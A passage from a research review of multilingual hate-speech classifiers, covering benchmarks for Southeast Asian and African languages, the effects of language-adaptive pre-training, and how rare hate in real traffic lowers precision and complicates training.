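| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.674 | 0.628 | 0.722 | 0.744 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.665 | 0.660 | 0.688 | 0.752 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.651 | 0.595 | 0.691 | 0.724 |
| Average | 0.742 | 0.667 | 0.713 | 0.776 |

The paper's abstract names Tagalog as the hardest language, but its introduction names Vietnamese and attributes the difficulty to the language's tones and limited training data. The scores rule out Vietnamese, since ten of the twelve models scored highest on it and none scored lowest. Eight models scored lowest on Tagalog, and the other four, including the two strongest, scored lowest on Thai.

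### Does scarce text explain the ranking?

At first sight, the amount of pre-training data seems to explain the differences between the four languages. In large web collections such as CC-100 and FineWeb-2, Indonesian and Vietnamese have the most text, Thai has less and Tagalog has by far the least. The average scores fall in nearly the same order. The weaker models' mistakes in Tagalog also suggest that they do not know the words. Qwen recognised 97% of the Vietnamese cases that described a group in very negative terms, but only 57% of the Tagalog ones. These are open insults, so subtle cultural context is unlikely to explain why Qwen missed them.

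The explanation works less well for the strongest models. o3-mini recognised 98% of the same Tagalog insults. It lost points in Tagalog mostly by flagging people who condemned hate, and it did worse in Thai, where it missed about a tenth of the open hate. It scored higher in Tamil (0.860) and Malay (0.859) than in Mandarin (0.833), which has far more text online than either. The comparison with Mandarin is not quite fair, though, because the Mandarin suite has additional tests with disguised spellings.

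The two SEA-LION models offer a more direct test, because AI Singapore made them by continuing the pre-training of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on text from the region. Compared with the original Llama, the SEA-LION version gained 14 points in Tamil, 7 in Indonesian and 2 in Vietnamese, but lost a point in Tagalog. The version built from Gemma gained nearly 3 points in Tamil but did slightly worse than the original in all four SEAHateCheck languages. More regional text therefore seems to have helped the model that was weak in the region's languages, but not the one that was already fairly good at them. The comparison is imperfect because the SEA-LION models also differ from the originals in their instruction training, and the regional text may have included little Tagalog.

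### The hardest tests were not the slang ones

According to the abstract, tests based on slang were the hardest. But none of the 22 tests is specifically about slang, and the closest one, hate expressed with slurs, has too few cases to support a ranking. Annotators checked only 28 slur cases each in Tagalog and Vietnamese, and not all of them were kept, so one mistake can move a score by ten points.

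In Ng and colleagues' detailed results, the models score lowest on counter-speech. In Vietnamese, the language with the highest scores overall, no model correctly classified more than 30% of the denouncements that quote hate, and in Singlish none exceeded 15%. Singlish is close to English, so a lack of text in the language can hardly be the reason. These models react to the hateful words inside the quotation, and presumably would do so in any language.

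Some of these errors may be disagreements about what counts as hate speech. In 21% of the French cases in Multilingual HateCheck, most annotators disagreed with the expert's label, compared with 0.7% of the Italian cases. Röttger and colleagues attribute most disagreements to annotators who did not follow the guidelines. Still, when native speakers labelled the French look-alikes that Sabadin and colleagues used, 55% of their labels were "hateful". A platform might reasonably want its classifier to send a post that repeats a hateful sentence to a human reviewer. SEAHateCheck has less of this problem because it includes only cases that received a unanimous vote.

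### When more labelled data lowered scores

Ng and colleagues then used LoRA to fine-tune the nine open models on 43,913 labelled posts, mostly from social media, with 5,000 posts for most languages, 3,913 for Malay and 10,000 for Singlish. They report that fine-tuning generally helped but lowered performance in Malay, Thai and Indonesian. They attribute this to a poor balance of hateful and harmless examples in the training posts for those languages.

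The table compares that explanation with the scores, averaged over the nine models.

| Language | Hateful share of training posts | Average change in F1 | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 29% | −1.8 points | 6 of 9 |
| Malay | 39% | +0.7 | 3 of 9 |
| Thai | 42% | +2.6 | 2 of 9 |
| Mandarin | 50% | −5.4 | 7 of 9 |
| Singlish | 50% | +5.1 | 2 of 9 |
| Tagalog | 50% | +7.5 | 1 of 9 |
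| Tamil | 50% | +6.4 | 0 of 9 |
| Vietnamese | 50% | +5.8 | 0 of 9 |

On these numbers, the claim holds for Indonesian, where two models lost about ten points. In Malay and Thai, some models got worse, but the average rose. Mandarin had the largest drop.

The balance of labels probably matters. Four of the five languages with balanced training posts gained at least five points, and none of the three others gained more than 2.6. In Indonesian, the models got worse at detecting several kinds of hate, including implicit insults, as one would expect after training on posts that are 71% harmless. But Mandarin had perfectly balanced training posts, so something else must have gone wrong there. Ng and colleagues suggest that the Mandarin tests include disguised spellings that are rare in the training posts, but Singlish has tests of that kind too, and it gained five points. The team could have settled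 whether imbalance caused the Indonesian losses by fine-tuning the models again on the 1,457 hateful Indonesian posts in the training sample and the same number of harmless ones.

The gain in Tagalog is the clearest evidence in the study that labelled data can make up for missing pre-training. Pangea's Tagalog score rose by 14 points, although Tagalog was the only tested language its developers had not trained it on. Before fine-tuning on a few thousand labelled posts per language, the nine models averaged 0.64 in Tagalog and 0.71 in Indonesian. Afterwards they averaged 0.71 and 0.70.

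After training, the SEA-LION model built from Llama scored nearly 16 points higher in Tagalog, largely because it flagged much more. Its accuracy rose from 58% to 100% on expressions of strong dislike for a group, but fell from 41% to 7% on denouncements that quote hate and from 99% to 71% on neutral mentions of a group. The classifier therefore got worse for people whose ordinary posts mention a minority. The training posts, which were tweets about Philippine elections, may have contained few harmless mentions of minorities or denouncements of hate.

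### What translated templates can show about real posts

Functional tests are better at finding a classifier's faults than at showing that it is good. If a classifier flags "I don't hate [group]", it will very likely flag similar sentences in real posts. Passing only shows that it can handle short, clear sentences. Röttger and colleagues make the same point and recommend using the suite alongside tests on real posts. Error rates on the suites also don't carry over to real posts, because the suites are about two-thirds hateful and their authors chose the harmless cases to be confusing.

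Translation also causes problems. Annotators told Ng and colleagues that some Indonesian sentences read like word-by-word translations from English, that some Thai slurs were too mild to make a sentence hateful, and that some harmless Thai sentences sounded aggressive. Strict filtering removes many such cases, but it also removes sentences on which native speakers disagree, which are common in real moderation. Annotators agreed least in Tagalog, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.77, compared with 0.90 in Indonesian. Some of the Tagalog gap may therefore come from the wording of the tests.

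The number of cases also makes the results look more precise than they are. The 4,072 Tagalog cases that annotators checked came from 212 templates, so a model that misreads one template can get about 19 cases wrong. Sabadin and colleagues measured this effect for implicit hate in the older suites, which have only about 20 such templates per language. If a system served all languages equally well, chance would still produce a gap between the best and worst language about 1.7 times as large as the number of cases suggests. Differences of two or three points between Thai and Tagalog are probably not meaningful.

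The templates also leave out much of how people write. Ng and colleagues' translators mostly kept to one language per sentence, although mixing Tagalog and English is common online, and the team leaves code-mixed tests to future work. *HateCheckHIn* (2022) has 34 tests for Hindi, including six multilingual ones, on which every model did very poorly. Both sets of templates also descend from the English HateCheck, which based its choice of tests partly on 21 interviews with staff of non-governmental organisations in Britain, the United States and Germany. Translating English templates can therefore miss hate speech that has no English equivalent, such as a Thai proverb that people use to demean a minority.

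## AfriHate: fifteen African languages with newly collected data

For *AfriHate* (2025), Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues collected 90,455 tweets in 15 African languages rather than translating test cases, and native speakers labelled each one as hateful, abusive or neutral. Hateful tweets include attacks on people for their politics, and abusive tweets are insulting but don't attack a group. The researchers tested both fine-tuned encoders and prompted LLMs on these tweets.

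### Finding tweets with few keywords to search for

Hateful posts are rare, so researchers usually find them by searching for slurs. Many of these languages had no long list of slurs, and Twitter's research interface supported only two of them, Amharic and Tigrinya. Muhammad and colleagues therefore searched by location, hashtag, user account and keyword. They asked native speakers for hateful, abusive or controversial words, and contacted influencers, whose followers sent in more through an anonymous form. The keyword lists ranged from 36 words in Swahili to 626 in Kinyarwanda.

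Even with this help, keywords did not reliably find hateful or abusive tweets. In a pilot, most of the Hausa tweets collected were neutral, because many words are insults only in some regions. For example, *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. In eight languages, annotators therefore first searched a pool of tweets for those likely to be hateful or abusive.

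Some languages needed different methods. Native speakers collected all the Kinyarwanda and Twi tweets by hand, partly from the accounts of public figures who often post abuse. For Swahili, the team relabelled tweets from three older datasets, and for Nigerian Pidgin it drew on a dataset that Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) built for *NaijaHate*. These methods produced enough abusive tweets to train on, but tweets that match a keyword or come from a known abuser are probably easier to recognise than most.

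### Annotators, agreement and imbalance

Crowdsourcing platforms have hardly any workers who speak these languages, so the team recruited and trained between 3 and 11 native speakers for each one. Three or four of them labelled each tweet, and the team kept the majority label.

The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa,

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

where P is the share of annotator pairs that chose the same label and k is the number of labels. With three labels, the lowest value, 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya, means that two annotators agreed on about 64% of tweets. The highest, 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and Zulu, means about 87%.

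This version of kappa assumes that annotators who guess use all labels equally often, so it overstates agreement on unbalanced datasets. In Twi, 84% of the tweets are abusive, so annotators who guessed labels in their actual proportions, without reading the tweets, would agree 72% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which takes these proportions into account, would be roughly 0.4 for Twi instead of 0.75.

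The datasets range from 1,250 tweets in Algerian Arabic to 21,092 in Swahili, and the share of hateful tweets ranges from 3% in Yorùbá to 58% in Tigrinya. Yorùbá has only 150 hateful tweets and Zulu 147. The paper describes every test set as having at least 100 tweets of each class, which is hard to reconcile with these totals. The Zulu test set is a sixth of the Zulu data. If it has a proportional share of the hateful tweets, it has about 25, and classifying one of them differently changes recall on the hateful class by four percentage points.

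### How AfroXLMR extends XLM-R

The best encoders in the study are versions of AfroXLMR. Alabi, Adelani and colleagues (2022) made AfroXLMR from XLM-R by language-adaptive pre-training and introduced it in *Adapting Pre-trained Language Models to African Languages via Multilingual Adaptive Fine-Tuning*.

1. Developers start from a finished encoder. XLM-R's 100 languages include eight African ones, among them Amharic, Hausa and Swahili, but not Igbo, Yorùbá or Zulu.
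2. They collect unlabelled text in the languages they want to improve. Alabi and colleagues gathered about 12 GB, mostly web pages and news, in 17 African languages plus English, French and Arabic.
3. They resume pre-training on this text. Alabi and colleagues made three passes over it. The vocabulary stays the same, so a Yorùbá word still splits into the same fragments, but the model gets more practice at combining them.
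4. They fine-tune the result on labelled examples, as with any encoder.

The 2022 paper did not test hate speech classification, but its other results fit the coverage explanation well. Adaptation raised the average F1 across languages from 74.6 to 78.2 on news topic classification, and most of the gain came from languages that were not in XLM-R's pre-training data. Yorùbá rose from 71.1 to 80.2 and Zulu from 70.0 to 79.6, while Swahili and English each gained less than a point.

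The gain on tweets was smaller, with average F1 on sentiment classification (positive, negative or neutral) rising from 71.5 to 72.8. One likely reason is that the added text contained few tweets. In another experiment in the same paper, small language modules trained on news instead of mostly Wikipedia text were about four points better at finding names in news articles.

### Scores by language

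Muhammad and colleagues mainly used AfroXLMR-76L, a later version of AfroXLMR whose pre-training covers all 15 languages. After fine-tuning on labelled tweets from all the languages together, it reached an average macro-F1 of 78.16. GPT-4o reached 61.89 with no examples in the prompt and 70.79 with 20. These averages leave out Swahili, the easiest language. Including it raises them to 79.0, 62.7 and 71.7.

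The table lists the languages from the encoder's best result to its worst. The text column shows how much text Alabi and colleagues used for the original AfroXLMR. They had no Tigrinya or Twi text, and their 1,300 MB of Arabic was not sorted by dialect.

| Language | Text added to XLM-R | Labelled tweets | Hateful | AfroXLMR-76L | GPT-4o, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 824 MB | 21,092 | 19% | 91.2 | 84.6 |
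| Igbo | 288 MB | 5,014 | 5% | 89.9 | 80.8 |
| Xhosa | 178 MB | 3,683 | 6% | 86.8 | 66.1 |
| Zulu | 701 MB | 4,308 | 3% | 86.8 | 71.4 |
| Hausa | 594 MB | 6,644 | 5% | 82.2 | 58.3 |
| Moroccan Arabic | – | 4,634 | 15% | 80.8 | 76.2 |
| Kinyarwanda | 84 MB | 4,722 | 27% | 79.6 | 74.9 |
| Twi | none | 3,901 | 11% | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| Oromo | 67 MB | 5,039 | 46% | 77.6 | 72.3 |
| Tigrinya | none | 5,072 | 58% | 77.6 | 59.6 |
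| Amharic | 1,300 MB | 4,958 | 45% | 75.3 | 68.1 |
| Yorùbá | 179 MB | 4,879 | 3% | 74.3 | 77.1 |
| Somali | 1,000 MB | 4,660 | 8% | 72.3 | 66.4 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 55 MB | 10,599 | 11% | 69.2 | 65.4 |
| Algerian Arabic | – | 1,250 | 13% | 63.3 | 78.7 |

The encoder's scores do not clearly follow the amount of text, the number of labelled training tweets or the share of tweets that are hateful. The rank correlation between score and amount of text is 0.18 across the 11 languages with a figure for text. Across all 15 languages, the correlation is 0.11 for the number of labelled tweets and −0.18 for the hateful share. With so few languages, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.5 to stand out from chance. Amharic and Somali have the most added text but score among the five lowest, while Xhosa has about a seventh as much text as Amharic and scores near the top. Pidgin has the second-largest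 set of labels and the second-lowest score.

Algerian Arabic, with only 716 training tweets, is the only language where a shortage of labels looks like the main problem. The encoder scored 53.5 when trained on those tweets alone and 63.3 when trained on all 15 languages. GPT-4o scored 73.8 without any examples, so the tweets are not unusually hard to classify.

The high score in Swahili is somewhat suspicious because two Swahili annotators agreed on only about 70% of tweets, while the classifier matched the majority label on about 90%. Many of the tweets come from older datasets on sentiment, misinformation and hate speech, so the classifier may have learned to recognise a tweet's source dataset, which would help it guess the label.

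### What the averages hide about hateful tweets

Many of the encoder's published scores look too high to be macro-F1. Muhammad and colleagues also report F1 for each class, from a single run. In Somali, the encoder scored 68.8 on abusive tweets, 32.9 on hateful ones and 81.0 on neutral ones. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these, 60.9, but the score in the main results is 72.3. Weighting each class by its number of tweets gives about 73. The weighted average is also closer to the published score in most of the other languages, so the main results may be weighted averages, in which a rare class has little effect. Some of the difference could also arise because the class scores come from one run and the main results are averages of five.

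The encoder's plain average over the 15 languages is 74.3 and GPT-4o's with 20 examples is 68.0, so the encoder still leads by about six points. On the hateful class alone, the averages are 67.0 and 62.1, and GPT-4o does better in five languages.

The largest difference is in Yorùbá, where an encoder fine-tuned only on Yorùbá scored an F1 of 6.9 on the hateful class and GPT-4o scored 53.0. The test set should have about 25 hateful tweets, few enough to work back from the scores to the counts. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + errors), where TP is the number of hateful tweets the classifier caught. The encoder's score fits one hateful tweet caught and 27 errors, while GPT-4o's fits 22 caught and 39 errors, most of them false alarms. The encoder had learned almost never to use the hateful label, but this can't be seen from its overall score.

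The number of hateful examples does not explain which languages have this problem. The encoder scored 91.2 on Igbo's 251 hateful tweets but only 49.1 on Pidgin's 1,177. Hateful tweets in Igbo may contain a few distinctive words, which would make them easy to learn from a small sample.

### Comparisons in which mostly the pre-training differs

Languages differ in many ways, so comparing encoders on the same tweets is more informative. Muhammad and colleagues tested AfriBERTa, a smaller encoder pre-trained from scratch on 11 African languages, but not the original XLM-R. Although those 11 languages do not include Xhosa or Zulu, AfriBERTa scored 81.1 in Xhosa and 83.8 in Zulu, compared with 82.5 and 83.4 for AfroXLMR, whose pre-training includes both. Pre-training on related languages such as Swahili and Kinyarwanda probably helped.

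Scores fell much more when the pre-training data lacked a language's script. AfriBERTa, which was pre-trained without any text in Arabic script, scored 30.5 in Algerian Arabic, about half of AfroXLMR's 61.2.

Tigrinya and Twi allow a similar comparison, because the newer encoder, AfroXLMR-76L, was pre-trained on text in both and AfroXLMR was not. With separate fine-tuning for each language, AfroXLMR-76L scored 1.8 points higher than AfroXLMR in Tigrinya and 0.5 lower in Twi. It scored about four points higher in Amharic, Oromo and Somali, which were in both encoders' pre-training data. The two encoders had different learning rates, so differences of this size may not come from the pre-training text. AfroXLMR was also pre-trained on plenty of Amharic, which is related to Tigrinya and uses the same script. These results show only that text in related languages and a few thousand labels can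 partly make up for a lack of pre-training text in a language, not that such text is useless.

In the most direct test, *AfroXLMR-Social*, Belay, Azime and colleagues (2025) continued AfroXLMR's pre-training on 3.56 million sentences from Twitter and news sites in 14 African languages, excluding the evaluation tweets. They then fine-tuned the original and the further-trained model on AfriHate. The extra pre-training raised the average macro-F1 from 64.5 to 68.9.

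More than a third of that gain comes from Yorùbá, where the score rose from 53.4 to 77.9. A Yorùbá classifier that does well on abusive and neutral tweets but never labels anything hateful would score about 55, so the original encoder probably missed the hateful class entirely. The extra text seems to have helped the classifier start using that label. This is a real improvement, but it depends on about 25 test tweets. Without Yorùbá, the average gain is three points.

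The gains did not increase with the amount of text added. The largest additions were in Zulu (867,000 sentences), where the score rose by 0.9 points, and Hausa (672,000), where it fell by 0.8. Igbo gained 5.3 points from 54,000 sentences.

The starting scores also show how much results depend on fine-tuning. Belay and colleagues reported 54.5 for AfroXLMR in Zulu and 50.9 in Xhosa, while Muhammad and colleagues reported 83.4 and 82.5 for an encoder of the same name on the same data. Part of the difference may be how they averaged the classes, but even the plain average for AfroXLMR-76L in Zulu was 81.0. On average, the two teams' AfroXLMR scores differ by nearly 12 points, more than twice the gain from the extra pre-training.

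*NaijaHate* has a better-controlled comparison, though on tweets that are mostly in English. Tonneau and colleagues continued XLM-R's pre-training on 198 million Nigerian tweets and compared the result with XLM-T, the encoder that Röttger and colleagues used for Multilingual HateCheck. XLM-T's extra pre-training used the same number of tweets, but from around the world. The two models were the same size and were fine-tuned on the same labelled tweets. They were scored on average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks hateful tweets above the rest. On a random sample of 30,000 Nigerian tweets, the Nigerian version scored 33.1 and XLM-T 22.5, with a margin of error of about four points on each score because only 49 of the tweets were hateful. The Nigerian version also led, by 90.2 to 84.5, on a second set of about 2,000 tweets that classifiers had ranked as likely hate, half of which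 were hateful.

Tonneau and colleagues then used all 2.2 billion of their Nigerian tweets, eleven times as many as before, and the score on the random sample barely changed, at 33.7. The kind of text mattered much more than the extra quantity. AfroXLMR, which was trained on additional web and news text in African languages, scored 24.7 against 22.1 for the original XLM-R, a difference within the margin of error.

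### The same step in Urdu

Language-adaptive pre-training helps some encoders more than others. In *Fake News Classification in Urdu*, Ali, Pfahringer and Smith (2025) continued the pre-training of XLM-R and mBERT on about a million Urdu news articles, then fine-tuned each model on four datasets of real and fake news. The table gives F1 before and after the extra pre-training.

| Dataset | Examples | XLM-R | mBERT |
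|---|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind | 10,083 headlines | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.93 |
| UFN2023 | 4,097 headlines | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.97 → 0.97 |
| UFN2021 | 2,000 articles | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.89 → 0.87 |
| UrduFake2021 | 1,300 articles | 0.82 → 0.83 | 0.58 → 0.69 |

XLM-R improved on all four, but only by one or two points. The smallest test set has about 260 articles, so a one-point gain there is only two or three articles, and the improvement across all four is better evidence than any single gain.

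mBERT's large gain on UrduFake2021 is misleading, because its accuracy on that dataset fell from 64% to 62%. The adapted mBERT caught more of the fake articles (recall rose from 0.43 to 0.73) but also called many more real ones fake (precision fell from 0.90 to 0.65). It seems to have become readier to answer "fake", without getting better at telling the two apart.

The extra pre-training did teach mBERT to predict Urdu news. Ali and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it fills a gap. mBERT's perplexity fell from 12.4 to 2.1, a larger drop than XLM-R's, from 11.1 to 3.3. Better word prediction in a language therefore does not guarantee better classification. It is also unclear how much of this applies to hate speech, because the added text was standard news prose, close in style to the test articles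 and unlike Urdu insults on social media.

### Encoders against prompted LLMs

Fine-tuned encoders beat the LLMs of 2024 in most of AfriHate's 15 languages. GPT-4o with 20 examples did better than AfroXLMR-76L only in Algerian Arabic and Yorùbá. Open LLMs were far behind, and the best of them, Gemma 2 27B, averaged 57.2 with 20 examples. The comparison was uneven, however, because the encoder was trained on about 62,000 labelled tweets and GPT-4o was given only 20. Muhammad and colleagues did not fine-tune any LLM on the data.

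Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues found a similar gap on the same dataset in *AfroBench* (2023, since updated). A fine-tuned AfroXLMR averaged 77.2. GPT-4o averaged 63.5 without examples and 69.3 with five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 62.1 and 64.1 respectively. They report the best result from several prompts for each LLM, which should, if anything, favour the LLMs.

A few examples helped GPT-4o more on hate speech than on most other tasks in *AfroBench*, probably because the line between abuse and hate is hard to convey in a definition. Gemini 1.5 Pro was given a Yorùbá tweet that insulted the intelligence of Igbo people. It labelled the tweet abusive when given no examples, apparently based on the insult alone, and hateful when given five.

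The definitions in the prompts may also not match the labels. About three quarters of the hateful Tigrinya tweets target people for their politics, but only one of Muhammad and colleagues' five prompts lists political affiliation in its definition of hate speech. This mismatch is not enough to explain GPT-4o's low score in Tigrinya, though, because with 20 examples the model scored no higher with that prompt than it did on average across all five.

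LLMs score higher on general language tasks in languages with more text. Ojo and colleagues ran seven tasks, including topic classification, mathematics and translation, in 14 African languages. Scores were highest in Swahili, which had over 2.4 GB of web text in the collection they used for comparison, and lowest in Wolof, which had about 5 MB. The pattern is much weaker on AfriHate. With 20 examples, GPT-4o scored lowest in Hausa and over 75 in Igbo and Twi, which have far less text. Good general performance in a language evidently doesn't guarantee that an LLM will separate abusive, hateful and neutral text as that language's annotators did.

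The encoders' lead is over models that are now two years old, and it may well have disappeared. Ojo and colleagues later added GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4, but only to the seven-task version of their benchmark, which does not include hate speech. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compares nine LLMs, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, which all still score higher in English than on average in African languages. In topic classification, however, Gemini 2.0 did about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. A similar improvement on hate speech would erase a six-point lead, but GPT-4o would have to gain about 20 points in Hausa and Xhosa to match the encoder.

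## One day of Twitter posts: what changes when hate is rare

Searching for hateful posts before labelling them, as the AfriHate team did, produces datasets with far more hate than real traffic. About 31% of the posts in English hate speech datasets are hateful, according to *NaijaHate* (Tonneau et al.), while estimates for large platforms range from 0.003% to 0.7%. Even a poor keyword search raises the share a lot. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017) used about 25,000 tweets containing words from a hate speech lexicon. Most annotators agreed that a tweet was hate speech for only 5% of them, but that is still many times the rate among random tweets.

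### A random sample of one day

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on random tweets from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four countries where most tweets are in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). A follow-up, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), used 540,000 labelled tweets from the same day, including 30,000 random ones per language and country. Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy of the time. The first author then checked every tweet that any of them had labelled hateful.

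Only 706 of the 240,000 random tweets in the eight languages were hateful, or 0.29%. The share was 0.60% in French and 0.11% in Portuguese, where 32 of the 30,000 labelled tweets were hateful. Few research teams could afford to build a training set by labelling random tweets.

### How rarity lowers precision

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If π is the share of posts that are hateful, its precision is

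0.8π / (0.8π + 0.1(1 − π)).

The table applies this to 10,000 posts.

| Hateful share | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 0.29% | 23 | 997 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The classifier in every row flags 80% of hateful posts and 10% of harmless ones, so a flag always multiplies the odds that a post is hateful by eight. Even odds become 8 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 8 to 99. If 0.29% of posts are hateful, a classifier that catches 80% of them can wrongly flag only about one in 430 harmless posts for half of its flags to be right.

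The calculation assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same in real traffic, which is unlikely. The false positive rate should fall, because random harmless posts are mostly easier to classify than harmless posts full of slurs. But recall probably falls too, because real hate is more varied than the hate in keyword samples. In *NaijaHate*, 94% of the hateful tweets in a random sample contained none of the researchers' keywords, compared with 7.5% in the sample collected with those keywords.

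### Scores on real tweets

Both studies of the September tweets measure average precision. To compute it, researchers sort posts from highest to lowest hate score, calculate the precision at each hateful post, and average the results. If the hateful posts rank 1st, 4th and 10th, the precisions are 1, 0.5 and 0.3, and the average is 0.6. If the posts are in random order, average precision is about equal to the share of posts that are hateful.

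In *HateDay*, the classifiers averaged 9.4% overall. The best classifier in each language averaged 23.1% for European languages and 9.3% for the others. Perspective API scored 53% or 59% on the usual English test sets (the paper gives both figures), but 11% on the random English tweets in the 2026 study.

The next table gives the best score for each language in that study. Tonneau and colleagues compared Perspective API with up to five of the most downloaded open classifiers per language, and Perspective API scored highest in all eight. The last column divides its score by the share of posts that are hateful, to show how much better it is than ranking the posts at random.

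| Language | Hateful share | Average precision | Multiple of a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 0.31 | 51 |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 0.28 | 87 |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 0.21 | 197 |
| German | 0.25% | 0.12 | 49 |
| English | 0.19% | 0.11 | 57 |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 0.08 | 32 |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 0.08 | 65 |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 0.02 | 4 |

The amount of text in a language does not explain this order. English has by far the most text on the web but comes fifth, and German has slightly more than Spanish but scores less than half as much. Neither the rarity of hate nor careless labelling can explain the Turkish result, because Turkish has the second-highest share of hate and its annotators agreed most often. A simpler explanation is that Jigsaw does not list Turkish among the languages Perspective API supports, and the one Turkish classifier in the comparison did no better.

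The rarity of hate explains some of the other differences. Tweets from India scored 0.28 and tweets from Kenya 0.10, although English dominates in both and Perspective API was the best classifier for both. But 0.56% of the Indian tweets were hateful, compared with 0.20% of the Kenyan ones, and both scores are about 50 times what a random order would get. Dividing by the random score also moves Indonesian ahead of English, German and French. This correction somewhat favours languages with little hate, because their highest possible multiple is larger. None of these scores is precise, since each language had only 30 to 180 hateful tweets.

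GPT-5.1, given no examples, reached high recall only at very low precision. The prompt may be part of the reason. Its definition of hate included "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, while the annotators were looking for direct attacks and incitement. This mismatch matters little when half the posts are hateful. But if 1% of tweets fit the wider definition and 0.29% fit the narrower one, a model that followed the prompt perfectly would have a precision of only 0.29. Stronger LLMs now exist, and they may be better at telling the two kinds of post apart.

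Most of the classifiers' false alarms were insults that didn't target anyone's group identity. These offensive tweets made up 38% of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores. Others quoted hate speech or depended on context.

*NaijaHate* shows the same fall with several classifiers on Nigerian tweets. Average precision was about 74% on tweets held out from the training data and 21% on the random sample. GPT-3.5 scored 60% on a set that was half hateful and 3% on the random sample. A classifier trained on American posts scored 84% on its own test set and 0.6% on the random Nigerian tweets. It wrongly flagged a Hausa greeting meaning "how are you" because the greeting contains a string that is an antisemitic slur in American English.

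The classifiers are much better at ranking tweets than at deciding whether each one is hateful. In the 2026 study, about half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2% with the highest scores. Reviewers who read the 32,000 highest-scoring tweets out of a million would find about 1,450 hateful ones, compared with about 93 if they read 32,000 chosen at random.

### What rarity does to training

Imbalance also makes a classifier harder to train. During fine-tuning, each labelled post adjusts the model's parameters towards the right answer for that post. If 1% of the posts are hateful, 99% of these adjustments come from harmless posts, and with 32 posts per update, 72% of updates include no hateful post. The model can also get a low average error by giving every post a 1% chance of being hateful, regardless of its text. That is roughly what happened to the AfriHate encoder that almost never labelled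 a Yorùbá tweet hateful.

*A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance* (Henning, Beluch and colleagues, 2022) groups remedies by whether they change the sampling, the data, the loss function, the stages of training or the model. It reports that finding a good remedy for a particular task is difficult.

**Reweighting** makes errors on the rare class cost more. A typical weight for class c is

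w_c = N / (K × n_c),

where N is the number of posts, K the number of classes and n_c the number of posts in the class. With 100 hateful posts in 10,000, a hateful post gets a weight of 50 and a harmless one about 0.5, so the model can no longer ignore the hateful class. Zubair chose this method for Roman Urdu, where it keeps all the harmless comments in the training data. But the model still learns what hate looks like from the same 100 posts.

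**Resampling** drops harmless posts or repeats hateful ones. Dropping harmless posts loses examples of harmless language, including the rude posts that cause most false alarms, and repeating hateful posts adds no new insults. *Case as Judge* (2026) provides some evidence of how much balance and variety matter, using a system that moderates posts by looking up similar past decisions instead of training on them. With a library of 40,000 cases, going from equal classes to a ratio of 8 to 1 cut macro-F1 from 83.8% to 69.3%, and recall on the worst class from 76.6% to 51.4%. Filling half of the library with near-duplicates cut macro-F1 to 76.3%.

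**Threshold-setting** corrects for hate being rarer in real traffic than in the training data. Suppose a classifier trained on half-hateful data gives a post a score of 0.9, and its scores are accurate probabilities on such data. The odds that the post is hateful are then 9 to 1. Where only 1% of posts are hateful, the odds fall to 9 to 99, a chance of about 8%, and a post needs a score of 0.99 to be as likely hateful as not. Raising the threshold therefore removes many false alarms, but it also misses more hate and leaves the ranking of posts unchanged. In *NaijaHate*, no threshold gave any classifier both precision and recall above 0.5. The trade-off also appears in Bluesky's moderation. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that 84% of the posts the service labelled were harmful, but that it had caught only 22% of the harmful posts in a random sample.

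### Why the damage is greater where labels are few

With enough labelled posts, even a rare class has thousands of examples. *Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025) uses a Bengali dataset with 35,522 training posts, which is large for the language, but only 122 are labelled as sexism. If the classes were weighted equally, each sexist post would count as much as 164 harmless ones, so a few odd or mislabelled posts could change what the classifier learns. The test set has only 29 sexist posts, so the margin of error on recall is up to 18 percentage points either way, which is too wide to show whether a remedy worked.

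Choosing a threshold has the same problem. It requires a labelled sample of ordinary posts, and 10,000 random posts would contain about 29 hateful ones at the average rate on Twitter. Developers working in English can draw on many datasets to make up for the shortage.

Active learning finds rare examples with less labelling. A classifier trained on a few labelled posts scores a large unlabelled collection, annotators label some of the posts it ranks highest, and the classifier trains again. Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (*Is More Data Better?*, 2022) simulated this on two datasets and found that it saved labelling effort, especially when abuse was rare. For *NaijaHate*, Tonneau and colleagues began with 1,607 tweets found by keyword, then ran 25 rounds of 100 tweets each. About a quarter of the new tweets were hateful, and 72.5% of those contained none of the search words. Classifiers trained on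 the new tweets did better on the random sample than classifiers trained on the same number of keyword tweets with the same class balance.

Pre-training matters partly because active learning needs a first classifier that ranks hate well above other posts, and a weak encoder may not provide one. Suitable pre-training can also make up for labelled data that covers a narrow range of posts. The encoder pre-trained on Nigerian tweets clearly outperformed BERTweet, which was pre-trained on English tweets, when both were fine-tuned only on tweets found by keyword. They performed about equally well when fine-tuned on the full training set.

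### Does the gap between languages widen?

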